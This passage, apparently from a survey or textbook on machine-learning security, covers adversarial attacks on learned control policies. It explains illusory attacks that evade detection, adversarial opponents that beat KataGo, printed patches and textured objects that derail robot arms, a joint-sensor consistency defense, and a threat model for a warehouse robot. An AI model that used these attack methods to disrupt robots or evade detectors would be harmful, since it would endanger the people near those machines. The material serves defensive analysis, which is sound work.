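A much larger change can be harder to detect than a small perturbation if the false observations are consistent. In one version of the attack, the attacker gives the policy a plausible but false starting position, then simulates how the cart and pole would respond to each of the policy's actions. The policy sees only the simulation, so it balances the simulated pole while the real one falls.

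#### Defining detectability

Franzmeyer and colleagues compare two probability distributions over everything the policy sees and does in an episode: P without an attack, and Q with one. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ)/Q(τ)],

where the sum covers every possible sequence τ of observations and actions. The attacker tries to minimize the victim's return while keeping this divergence below a chosen threshold. If the divergence is zero, no detector that sees only these sequences can do better than guessing, however large the changes are. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

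Their simplest example has two starting states, labeled X and Y here. An episode starts in X one-third of the time and in Y two-thirds of the time. The victim chooses one action, and then the episode ends.

| Attack | What the victim sees in X | What the victim sees in Y | How often the victim sees X | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | Y | 1/3 | 1 |
| Ordinary | Y | X | 2/3 | 0 |
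| Perfect illusory | Y | X half the time, Y half the time | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Over 30 episodes, the victim would normally see X about 10 times, but the ordinary attack shows it about 20 times. The illusory attack keeps the usual frequency by showing the true state in half of the episodes that start in Y. This keeps the attack hidden, but it also lets the victim keep an average return of 1/6.

#### Detection in simulated control tasks

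Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested attacks on four simulated control tasks, including the cart and pole. They gave the victim a detector trained on normal episodes, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. When attacks had an l2 budget of 0.2 per step, the detector caught earlier kinds almost every time but rarely caught those trained to limit the KL divergence.

The earlier attacks did more damage than the illusory attacks when nobody acted on the alarms. When the researchers assumed that an alarm stopped all the damage in that episode, the earlier attacks did almost none and the illusory attacks did the most on average. The ranking therefore depends on whether the system has a safe response to an alarm. A drone can respond safely if it is able to land, for example, but it may have no safe response in a narrow tunnel.

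Ten people also watched videos of the two easiest tasks, cart-pole and pendulum. They usually noticed the earlier attacks, but they judged videos of illusory attacks to be normal almost as often as videos with no attack. With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

#### What the new limit assumes

A detectability limit fits a stealthy attacker better than a norm limit does, but it requires other assumptions. The attackers in these experiments could test their attacks on the victim's policy and knew how the environment responds to actions. A designer also has to decide how long the attack must stay hidden. The divergences of independent episodes add up, so a limit of 0.01 per episode allows a total divergence of 5 after 500 episodes. A defender who keeps long records therefore has much more evidence than one who judges each episode separately.

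The guarantee also covers only the observations that the attacker controls. An attacker who simulates a balanced pole has to falsify every observation the detector receives. If the detector also receives an unaltered reading from a separate sensor on the real pole, the attack is no longer perfect, because that reading will show the pole falling.

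## What can an attacker do who cannot touch the raw input?

An attacker who cannot directly alter a policy's input can still act in the same environment or place an object where the policy's camera will see it. Researchers have used both methods to make policies fail, in simulated sports, in Go and on real robot arms. The sensor readings in these attacks are accurate. If a robot sees its opponent lying on the ground, the opponent really is lying there, so limiting false readings offers no protection.

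### An opponent that falls over and wins

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents that could only move their own simulated bodies. They argue that this is closer to what most attackers can do. A pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera image by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

Their model is a two-player Markov game, which extends an MDP to two agents with separate actions and rewards. The next state depends on the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action v, according to a transition function T(s, a, v). The victim's policy πᵥ is frozen, so the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment:

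T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from πᵥ(·|s).

Because the victim's policy is frozen, the attacker has an ordinary MDP to solve, as with the SA-MDP, but its actions are now movements instead of false observations. The attacker may play against the victim as often as it likes and observe the victim's actions, but it cannot see the victim's parameters. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

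The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which policies train against earlier versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

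Strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner. A blocker that moved at random and another that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games. The result was less clear in a penalty shootout, where these two opponents won between 30% and 50% of the time.

The attack was weaker where the rules limited it. In sumo wrestling, the adversary loses immediately if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the kneeling adversary did worse than normal opponents. The attack was weaker still when both wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the four-legged adversary controls only 15 of the position values that the victim sees, compared with 24 for the humanoid. A four-legged body is probably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't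 confirm their explanation.

#### What the masking test proves

To test whether the adversarial blocker won simply by getting in the way, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing the part of its input that gives the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. They changed nothing else about the runner, the blocker or the physics.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
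|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

The masked runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary's body was still on the field, so if it had been winning by blocking the runner, it should have kept winning. The experiment changed only what the runner saw, which is strong evidence that the adversary had won by influencing the runner's observations. The experiment does not show which features of the adversary's pose cause the runner to fall, and the result applies only to the adversaries tested.

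Masking the runner is a poor defense, because the masked runner lost to a normal blocker far more often than the unmasked runner did. Based on the figures in the table, masking improves the runner's overall win rate only if more than about 27% of its opponents are adversarial.

#### Training against the adversary

Giving the runner extra training against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. When this training used only the adversary, the runner lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. Mixing both kinds of opponent in training largely avoided this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

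When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack against both versions of the retrained runner, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, but they did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. The researchers take the change in tactics as a sign of progress, since the retrained runner had become harder to confuse and the adversary had to interfere with it physically.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

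These victims were not especially capable, so a stronger policy might not have shared their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and a few thousand make the program much stronger than any human.

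The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. While preparing the attack, it may run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see the network's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-source program has at least this much access. Other researchers had attacked KataGo by adding two stones to the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues consider that unrealistic, because an attacker who could force the program's moves could make it resign.

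Their first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

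They repeated the attack against this protected version and found a second weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the protected version at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games against the unprotected version at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

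The adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo themselves. So even a strong record against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how a policy performs in the worst case.

The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against, but in only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. However, one of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Someone who has learned the strategy needs no access to the program beyond being able to play against it.

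#### Three attempts at a defense

A move in Go has no meaningful norm, so a defender cannot state a budget ε. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) uses other measures of robustness, including whether an attacker can make the program commit losing blunders that a human would avoid, and how much computation an attacker needs to train a successful adversary.

"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, starts a small share of training games from positions where a cyclic attack is under way. The second alternates between training an adversary and training the victim to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaces KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional architecture caused the vulnerability.

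The first two defenses worked against the attacks used in training. For example, the original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023. The table shows the results of training new adversaries. The first row comes from Wang, Gleave and colleagues, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
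|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. The separately trained adversary in the last row took less than 5%, although it became less effective when KataGo searched more.

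The vision transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions, but they did not test this explanation.

The defenses made the programs harder to beat with deep search than the original KataGo. But a victim that had learned to defeat one kind of ring often failed against a slightly different one, while human players find the variations about equally easy to handle. Go should also favour the defender, since the attacker can choose only among legal moves, whereas a robot's surroundings offer many more possibilities.

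### Patches and objects in a robot's workspace

Four studies from 2026 consider an attacker who puts something in view of a robot run by a vision-language-action model:

- Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, limit how much of the task the attacker sees before designing a patch.
- Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, make patches that look like ordinary pictures instead of noise.
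- Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, use a small ball with a printed texture.
- Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, put a patch beneath the object they want the robot to mishandle.

None of these attackers can change the robot's software, its instructions or its joint readings. They differ in what they know and want:

| Study | Patch or object | Access to the model | What the attacker sees of the task | Goal |
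|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Flat patch | Queries, plus internal information such as attention maps | The first 10 to 40 frames | Make the task fail |
| Han and colleagues | Natural-looking flat patch | Full access in one version, predicted actions only in the other | Frames from several runs | Make the robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still |
| Yang and colleagues | Ball with a radius of 3 cm | Outputs only | Whole runs in a simulator | Make the task fail |
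| Liu and colleagues | Square patch, 25 cm wide | Full access to a different model, none to the victim | Recorded moments from ten simulated tasks | Make the robot mishandle a chosen object |

#### How often the robots still succeeded

The next table converts the main results to task success rates. The "Harmless patch" column shows results with a patch that was not optimized to cause errors. A dash means the study reports no such test. For Han and colleagues, the table shows the version of the attack that uses only the model's predicted actions. The last column gives ranges for Liu and colleagues because they made two versions of their patch.

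| Study and victim | Where tested | Nothing added | Harmless patch | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues, bottle task | Real arm | 72% | – | 12% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, toy tiger task | Real arm | 58% | – | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues, RDT model | Real two-armed robot | 43.2% | – | 17.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, Pi0 model | Real two-armed robot | 60.2% | – | 28.4% |
| Han and colleagues, OpenVLA | Simulation | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
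| Han and colleagues, π0-FAST | Simulation | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues, LaWAM | Simulation | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8–41.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, Cosmos Policy | Simulation | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8–41.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | Simulation | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3–50.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, π0 | Simulation | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3–26.0% |

The harmless patches matter because any unfamiliar object can distract these robots. Papers on patches usually report an "attack success rate", the share of runs that fail for any reason. For OpenVLA, Han and colleagues report a rate of 86.0%, but the same model failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. The content of the patch therefore accounts for about 46 of the 86 percentage points. With full access to the model, their attack made every simulated run fail.

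Han and colleagues also report a 79.3% failure rate for OpenVLA under "physical" patches when the attacker sees only predicted actions. They designed these patches using a model trained on real-world data, but measured the failure rate in simulation.

#### Seeing only the start of a task

Wang, Han and colleagues criticize earlier work for assuming that the attacker knows the whole run when designing a patch. In their simulations, an attacker who saw the first 30 frames made OpenVLA fail 81.0% of the time on average, and one who saw only 10 frames made it fail 58.7% of the time. Compressing or blurring the images before they reached the model lowered the 81.0% failure rate by less than two percentage points.

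The simulations paste the patch into the camera image, so they do not test changes in lighting or viewing angle. They also switch the patch on partway through the same run the attacker has been watching. Calculating a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, not counting printing, so a real attacker would probably have to watch one run and attack a later run of the same task.

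The tests on a real arm are better evidence that the patch works in practice. The researchers printed it 18 centimetres wide, mounted it facing the overhead camera and ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. The falls from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% are too large to be due to chance. But the tests didn't include a harmless patch for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern.

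#### The textured ball

Yang and colleagues also reported no test with a plain ball, but their simulations provide some indirect evidence that the texture matters. The full attack lowered average success by 31 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model and the difficulty of the scene. Balls of the same size whose textures were designed for only one of the attack's three aims lowered it by 8 to 19 points, so at least part of the full effect must come from the texture.

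On a clear desktop, the ball eliminated about half of the two models' successes. In scenes with clutter and varied lighting, it eliminated about 94% of them, leaving a success rate of around 2%. The ball lowered the success rate by 14 to 19 percentage points even when it was visible to only one of the robot's three cameras.

#### Choosing the action or the object

An attacker who wants a particular result needs more control than one who wants any failure. Han and colleagues demonstrated such control on a real arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. Within a single task, the arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when the researchers removed it and stopped again when they put it back. Like the masking test, this is good evidence that the patch caused the arm to stop, but the researchers report no success rate for the real arm.

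The version of this attack that needs no access to the model's internals used 204,800 queries per patch by default. Most practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey would not allow that many queries, but an attacker could send them to a downloaded copy of the same model.

Liu and colleagues' attacker does not need to query the victim. The researchers designed each patch on one open model, FastWAM, then used it unchanged against the four policies in the table. Two of these, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. Transfer depended heavily on the method. Four rival patch attacks, also designed on FastWAM, left average success on the same policies between 35% and 89%.

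The patches' location mattered as much as their content. Moving them away from the target object to three fixed spots on the table raised the robot's average success rate to between 50% and 91%. In another test, the robot had to move two objects, and the patch was beneath the second. It succeeded in only 10 of 300 runs with one version of the patch and 7 of 300 with the other. In 87% and 90% of the failed runs, respectively, it still handled the first object correctly.

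This suggests that an attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles. However, a robot that struggles partway through a task will tend to fail at the later step anyway, and the researchers did not repeat this test with a harmless patch. They also printed both patches and report that the patches disrupted a real robot, with details in a supplement.

All four attacks require someone to put an object in the robot's workspace, and that person could often just cover the camera. Gilmer and colleagues raised a similar objection about stop signs. A patch is more useful than covering the camera if the attacker wants to cause a specific failure or reuse one design against many robots.

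### Checking vision against the robot's joints

A patch can mislead a robot's vision, but it cannot change the position of the robot's arm. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, base a defense on this fact. They first examined patches that disrupt many tasks and found that they distort the model's perception of the robot itself. Some look to the model like a second arm, while others weaken the visual features of the real one.

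The defense requires no retraining of the model and compares two estimates of where the arm is in the camera image. One comes from the joint sensors, combined with the arm's known shape and the camera's position. The other comes from the parts of the image that the model's own vision network represents as robot-like. If the estimates are too far apart, the defense reports an attack. It then hides the image regions that contribute most to the mismatch, a few at a time, until the estimates agree or it reaches a limit.

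The researchers set the alarm threshold without using examples of attacks. In simulation, the system detected 97.8% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of normal frames. At the 1.7% rate, a 300-frame task would have about five false alarms. These seem to do little harm, since the defense changed success rates by at most three points when there was no attack.

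Under seven patch attacks, OpenVLA succeeded in at most 10% of simulated runs without the defense and in 42% to 75% with it, depending on the attack and the type of task. Its normal range was 53% to 78%. Wang, Xu and Li also tested a real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl:

| Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| No patch | 19 of 20 |
| Patch, no defense | 5 of 20 |
| Patch, with defense | 16 of 20 |

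Unlike Lin and colleagues' detector for Atari policies, this defense has been tested against attackers who knew how it worked. One adaptive attack took the detector's score into account when creating patches. A patch could then avoid detection or do serious damage, but not both, and the patches that were hardest to detect did about as little damage as random noise. This is encouraging, but the researchers adapted only one attack, against one model and one group of simulated tasks. The Go results show that a new search by a determined attacker can change such results substantially.

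The defense also depends on accurate joint readings and camera calibration. An attacker who has broken into the robot's software, like the one in Fan and colleagues' trial, might falsify the joint readings to match the false image. An accidental knock to the camera can also raise an alarm, which is a useful warning, but hiding parts of the image will not correct the camera's position.

Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that their method can miss an attack that changes how the model sees an object without affecting how it sees the robot. They did not test it against any of the four attacks above. At least two of them might avoid detection because Wang, Han and colleagues' patch draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, and Liu and colleagues' patch works best beneath the object. An adversarial policy would cause no mismatch if the victim's view of its own body stayed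 accurate while its opponent lay on the ground.

CertVLA, a slower alternative, hides different parts of the image in turn and checks whether the model's actions stay consistent. According to Wang, Xu and Li, it can certify robustness to some patches but has to run the model several times for each decision.

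## How should a system that contains a learned policy be threat modeled?

A team should start with the whole system, as it would for ordinary software. It traces data from the outside world to the machine's actions and asks who could alter the data at each trust boundary, and by how much. Small changes to the policy's raw input are one threat among many, and the team can rule them out at some boundaries without retraining the policy. Microsoft has published guidance on this kind of threat modeling since 2019, though it deals mostly with classifiers and language models rather than robots.

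### Microsoft's 2019 guide

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, extended Microsoft's existing process with questions for design reviews and a list of 11 threats. The questions include whether the team has defined a well-formed input, what the system does with any other input, and how the team would notice wrong outputs that cause no error message. Marshall and colleagues also tell teams to assume that the training data and its supplier are already compromised, which brings training data stores into the threat model.

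For each threat, they give a parallel from ordinary software security and, in most cases, a severity rating. These are the entries closest to attacks on a policy:

| Threat | Parallel in ordinary software | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model give a label the attacker chose | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Making the model give any wrong label | Temporary denial of service | Important |
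| Lowering the model's confidence in the right label | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Fooling the model with a physical change, such as coloured light on a stop sign | Elevation of privilege or remote code execution | Critical |
| Corrupting training data so that the model errs on particular examples | A compromised computer on the network | Critical |
| Exploiting a flaw in the software around the model | A compromised open-source component or web server | Up to Critical |

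The lower rating for random errors makes sense for a spam filter, where a wrong label is usually a nuisance. It suits a robot less well, because a random steering error near a person could be as harmful as one an attacker chose. A robotics team would do better to rate each threat by the worst physical result it could cause. Marshall and colleagues' companion list for sorting reported bugs covers only deliberate attacks, so the team also needs another way to record accidental failures.

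The suggested mitigations include adversarial training, certified defenses and a minimum delay between queries. Marshall and colleagues acknowledged that a delay may not help if attackers can develop the attack on a different model, because the service then receives no suspicious traffic. They also judged that attackers still found it easier to compromise the software beneath a model than to attack the model. They gave no figures for this judgment, but Apruzzese and colleagues later found a similar preference for simple methods among people who run phishing sites.

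### Shostack's objections

Shostack welcomed the guide but criticized it in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020). He would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to reveal perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. STRIDE prompts engineers to ask whether someone could tamper with a camera image. But an engineer who has never heard of adversarial examples has little reason to think that changing each pixel by one brightness step could matter, because most software would be unaffected.

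Shostack also objected that Microsoft's list of attacks came without a model of the system under attack. One entry describes noise that makes a classifier label a normal X-ray abnormal, and lists the attack as requiring no special privileges. He sketched a plausible hospital system to show why this is doubtful. Someone might obtain a copy of the X-ray and alter it, but to affect the diagnosis they would have to put it back, which requires permission to write to the hospital's image store. The Atari attack with a budget of 0.001 also requires access, in this case to the numbers inside the player's software.

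Shostack thought several of Microsoft's review questions amounted to asking whether the data-flow diagram included the training data. He suggested putting the questions in the future tense, as in "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?", so teams ask them while they can still change the design. He left open whether analysts should fit the new attacks into STRIDE or use a separate list.

### Catalogues of attacks and lists of assets

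In October 2020, Microsoft and the research organization MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of MITRE ATLAS. It arranges attacks on machine learning in the same format as ATT&CK, a catalogue many security analysts already use for ordinary intrusion techniques. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

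Microsoft also reported that attackers combined adversarial machine learning with phishing and moving between computers inside a network. A perturbation may therefore be the last step in a conventional break-in, and a team can stop it by blocking an earlier step.

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, argue that a catalogue like ATLAS makes teams do too much work, because they have to examine their product again for each attack. These Intel researchers propose analysing the product once, starting from its assets. For an AI system, the assets include the training data, the model, and the inputs and outputs of the running system. The method has four steps before the team chooses mitigations:

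1. For each asset, list what an attacker could do to it by exploiting weaknesses in the product, such as read it, add to it or change it.
2. For components from other suppliers, write down what an attacker might already have done to them, with reasons based on the supplier's reputation and records of the component's origin.
3. Break each known attack down into the minimum capabilities it requires.
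4. Compare the lists. An attack is in scope if the attacker could obtain every capability it requires.

Suppose an advertiser wants to get banned images past a filter by planting a hidden trigger in the filter's training data. The advertiser must be able to add training examples and submit advertisements containing the trigger. If either is impossible, the attack is out of scope.

The method also divides the work sensibly, because a hardware engineer can report that an attacker could briefly alter the model's parameters while it is running, and doesn't need to know which attacks on machine learning this makes possible. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' example is a system that retrieves documents for a language model, so a robotics team has to add physical assets and attacker capabilities, such as placing an object in an aisle.

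The team can record an attacker's capabilities using the scale in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021), which runs from reading data to injecting, modifying and corrupting it. The scale does not include how large a modification can be, which matters most for a perturbation budget.

In 2026, Microsoft also advised teams to start with assets, map the system as it actually operates, and decide which actions the system must never take. This guidance mainly covers systems that follow written instructions. A shorter version, *Complete AI threat modeling*, still refers readers to the 2019 guide.

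### A warehouse robot steered by camera

Suppose a company uses 20 robots to carry boxes along warehouse aisles. Each robot takes 20 pictures a second and travels at up to 2 metres per second, so it moves at most 10 centimetres between pictures. The policy runs on a server elsewhere in the building. Data passes through the system as follows:

1. Light from the aisle enters the camera through the lens.
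2. The camera driver, a program on the robot's computer, produces an 8-bit image.
3. The wireless network carries the image to the server.
4. Preprocessing software shrinks the image to 200 by 200 pixels and converts each brightness value to a decimal between 0 and 1.
5. The policy turns these numbers into a speed and a steering angle.
6. The wireless network carries this command back to the robot.
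7. An action limiter, which is a separate controller on the robot, reduces or rejects unsafe commands and sends the rest to the motors.

The diagram also needs a store for the policy's parameters and another for the recordings that the supplier uses to retrain it. The most important asset is the safety of people in the aisles. Others are the stock, the company's ability to fill orders, the footage of its workers and the policy itself. The team sets one absolute rule that a robot must never drive toward a person within its stopping distance.

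The next table lists the places where someone could alter the data or the programs that handle it.

| Place | Who can write there | What limits the change | STRIDE category | First mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | Anyone who enters it or sends in a box | What they can print, carry or project | Spoofing, tampering | A laser scanner that can stop the robot without the policy |
| Lens | Anyone who can touch the robot | Nothing, since a sticker can cover the whole view | Tampering, denial of service | Stop when the picture is blocked or frozen |
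| Driver | Technicians, intruders on the robot's computer, the supplier of updates | The 8-bit image format | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Accept only updates with a valid digital signature |
| Network, robot to server | Anyone who gets onto the wireless network | The 8-bit image format | Spoofing, tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Encrypt and authenticate every image |
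| Preprocessing | Intruders and other programs on the server | Nothing, if they control the software | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Isolate it from other programs |
| Stored policy | The supplier, server administrators | Nothing, since they can replace the file | Tampering | Check the supplier's signature before loading |
| Network, server to robot | Anyone who gets onto the wireless network | The range of speeds and angles the limiter accepts | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service | Authenticate every command |
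| Limiter and motors | Technicians | The power of the motors | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Prevent changes to the limiter over the network |

STRIDE has no category for physical harm, so the team also checks whether the change in each row could injure someone, and in this system nearly every change could.

#### Where the small-perturbation model fits

A small budget could describe changes at three of the eight places: the driver, the network link to the server and the preprocessing software. An attacker can set individual pixel values there. The driver and the link handle 8-bit images, whose smallest step is about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is possible only after preprocessing.

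An attacker at any of these places could also replace the whole image with a picture of an empty aisle, so the perturbation budget should be based on what the company's monitoring can detect.

The small-perturbation threat model does not cover a poster in the robot's aisle. A poster that fills a tenth of the picture changes about 4,000 of the 40,000 pixels. If it changes some of them by 0.5, the l∞ size of the perturbation is 50 times a typical budget of 0.01. The model also does not cover an attacker who replaces the policy file or sends the robot a false command, since neither attack involves the raw input.

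#### What authentication removes

The robot and the server share a secret key to authenticate images. The robot uses the key to calculate a short code from each image and its frame number, then sends the code with the image and frame number. The server repeats the calculation and discards the image if the codes differ. Changing one pixel by a single brightness step makes the codes differ. The frame number lets the server reject old images. The same method protects the commands the server sends back.

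The table applies the asset-based method to an attacker who is on the wireless network but doesn't have the key. The last two attacks also require access to the aisle.

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | Possible without authentication? | Possible with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation | Alter images in transit, and know the policy or a similar one | Yes | No |
| Replay | Record images and send them again later | Yes | No |
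| False command | Send a speed and steering angle to the robot | Yes | No |
| Printed patch | Put an object in view, and know the policy or a similar one | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden trigger | Add recordings to the training data, and show the trigger to the camera | If the supplier doesn't screen recordings | If the supplier doesn't screen recordings |

Robust training addresses only the first of these attacks, and only up to the perturbation budget used in training. It can also reduce the policy's performance, whereas authentication leaves the policy unchanged. Authentication therefore probably protects the network with smaller drawbacks, although this conclusion comes from how the two measures work rather than from a measured comparison.

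Authentication doesn't protect against someone who controls the robot's computer, because they can use its key to authenticate false images. It also can't prevent anyone from jamming the network, so the robot has to stop when valid commands no longer arrive. An intruder who controls the server could perturb the policy's input, but they have little reason to, because they could also send any command directly. Isolating the preprocessing software helps against an intruder who has only taken over another, less privileged program on the same server.

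### Deciding which threats come first

In its 2026 guidance, Microsoft advises against the traditional method of multiplying a threat's impact by its likelihood. Howard's version, described earlier, scores damage and likelihood from 1 to 10. It would rank a frequent delay (2 × 9 = 18) above a fatal collision (10 × 1 = 10).

The newer advice is to rank threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the type of response. A team might rely on human review for a rare but severe failure, while a frequent one needs automatic controls. Microsoft also warns that rare events become common at scale. If the 20 robots work 16 hours a day, the policy makes about 23 million decisions daily, so an error that occurs once in a million decisions would occur about 23 times a day.

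Many of the threats to this robot could injure someone, so the team can't rank them by impact alone. It can rank threats with similar impact by how hard each attack would be. Sending a false command requires access to the network and knowledge of the message format, while making a patch that works on this policy also requires machine learning expertise. The team would therefore authenticate commands before training the policy to resist patches. It would also install the laser scanner early, which reduces the harm from many of the other attacks.

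### Measures outside the policy

#### Raising the attacker's cost

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) takes ten design principles that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975 and applies them to machine learning. One of them, work factor, compares the resources needed to defeat a protection with those the attacker has. Papernot's example is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of websites. A puzzle that no program can solve is of little use if the attacker can cheaply pay people to solve it.

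Evtimov and colleagues recommend defenses that add little work for the defender and a lot for the attacker. They found that how a system collects its inputs can have this effect. Replacing an image file is easy, but projecting a false object takes special equipment or a precise arrangement, and designing a patch takes knowledge of machine learning and of the model. Objects that fool depth sensors are harder to make and more conspicuous. Authentication is therefore worthwhile for the warehouse even though it doesn't prevent patches, because it forces the attacker to enter the aisle.

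An attack can take even less effort if one design works on many robots. Liu and colleagues' patch disrupted four policies that they had not used to design it. A team should therefore consider how much effort an attacker would need to use a downloaded patch, as well as to design a new one.

#### Lockouts

Since attackers seldom succeed on their first attempt, Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a system stop processing inputs and revealing its responses after several wrong ones. They give no measurements of how well this works.

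Suppose an attacker has to hold up 200 different patterns in front of the robot to find one that works. If the attacker could test a new pattern with every picture the robot takes, the search would take 10 seconds. If the robot stopped after every three suspicious pictures and waited 10 minutes for an inspection, the search would take about 11 hours, and the robot would call a member of staff 66 times.

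The survey by Grosse and colleagues offers some indirect support for a lockout. Nine of the 11 published attacks they examined needed at least 100 queries, so a limit below 100 would have blocked those nine in their published form. But a lockout does nothing against attackers who practise on their own copy of the policy. It also lets a vandal easily stop the robot's work by showing it something suspicious whenever it passes.

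#### Different kinds of sensor

Evtimov and colleagues expect attacks to become harder when a system combines unrelated kinds of input. The robot arm that checked its camera against its joint sensors is some evidence for this.

Adding more cameras may help less than adding a different kind of sensor. Yang and colleagues' textured ball did harm even when only one of the robot's three cameras could see it. A laser scanner is a better addition to the warehouse camera, because a printed pattern that looks like an empty aisle does not change the distance to the box behind it. The scanner must also have its own connection to the limiter, because an intruder could falsify both its readings and the images if they passed through the same server.

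#### Consistency over time

Evtimov and colleagues suggest treating sharp changes in a model's predictions as a possible sign of attack, because misleading objects tend to fool the model in some video frames and not in others. The warehouse robot moves at most 10 centimetres between pictures, so if its estimated distance to the end of an aisle jumps by a metre from one picture to the next, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

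This check probably works best against attackers who don't know about it. In simulations by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the detector rarely caught attacks trained to produce consistent observations. A printed patch gives the attacker less control over the robot's observations than those attacks had, because it has to work from every angle as the robot approaches. A team should still test the check against patches designed to pass it.

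#### Guarding the policy instead of retraining it

Evtimov and colleagues found that fixing a model in a working product could be slow, because other programs depended on its outputs having a particular distribution. Some systems had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data. They found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and put separate defenses in front of it, which engineers could update as soon as they learned of a new attack.

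Those defenses have weaknesses too. A robot should ignore a printed picture of a corridor, but it is hard to train a filter to recognize one because, as Evtimov and colleagues point out, the large labeled image datasets do not distinguish printed objects from real ones. The filter may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples. In the RoAd-RL benchmark, a detector that replaced suspicious inputs did more damage than the attacks. A team should therefore measure how the robot performs when the defense is on and there is no attack.

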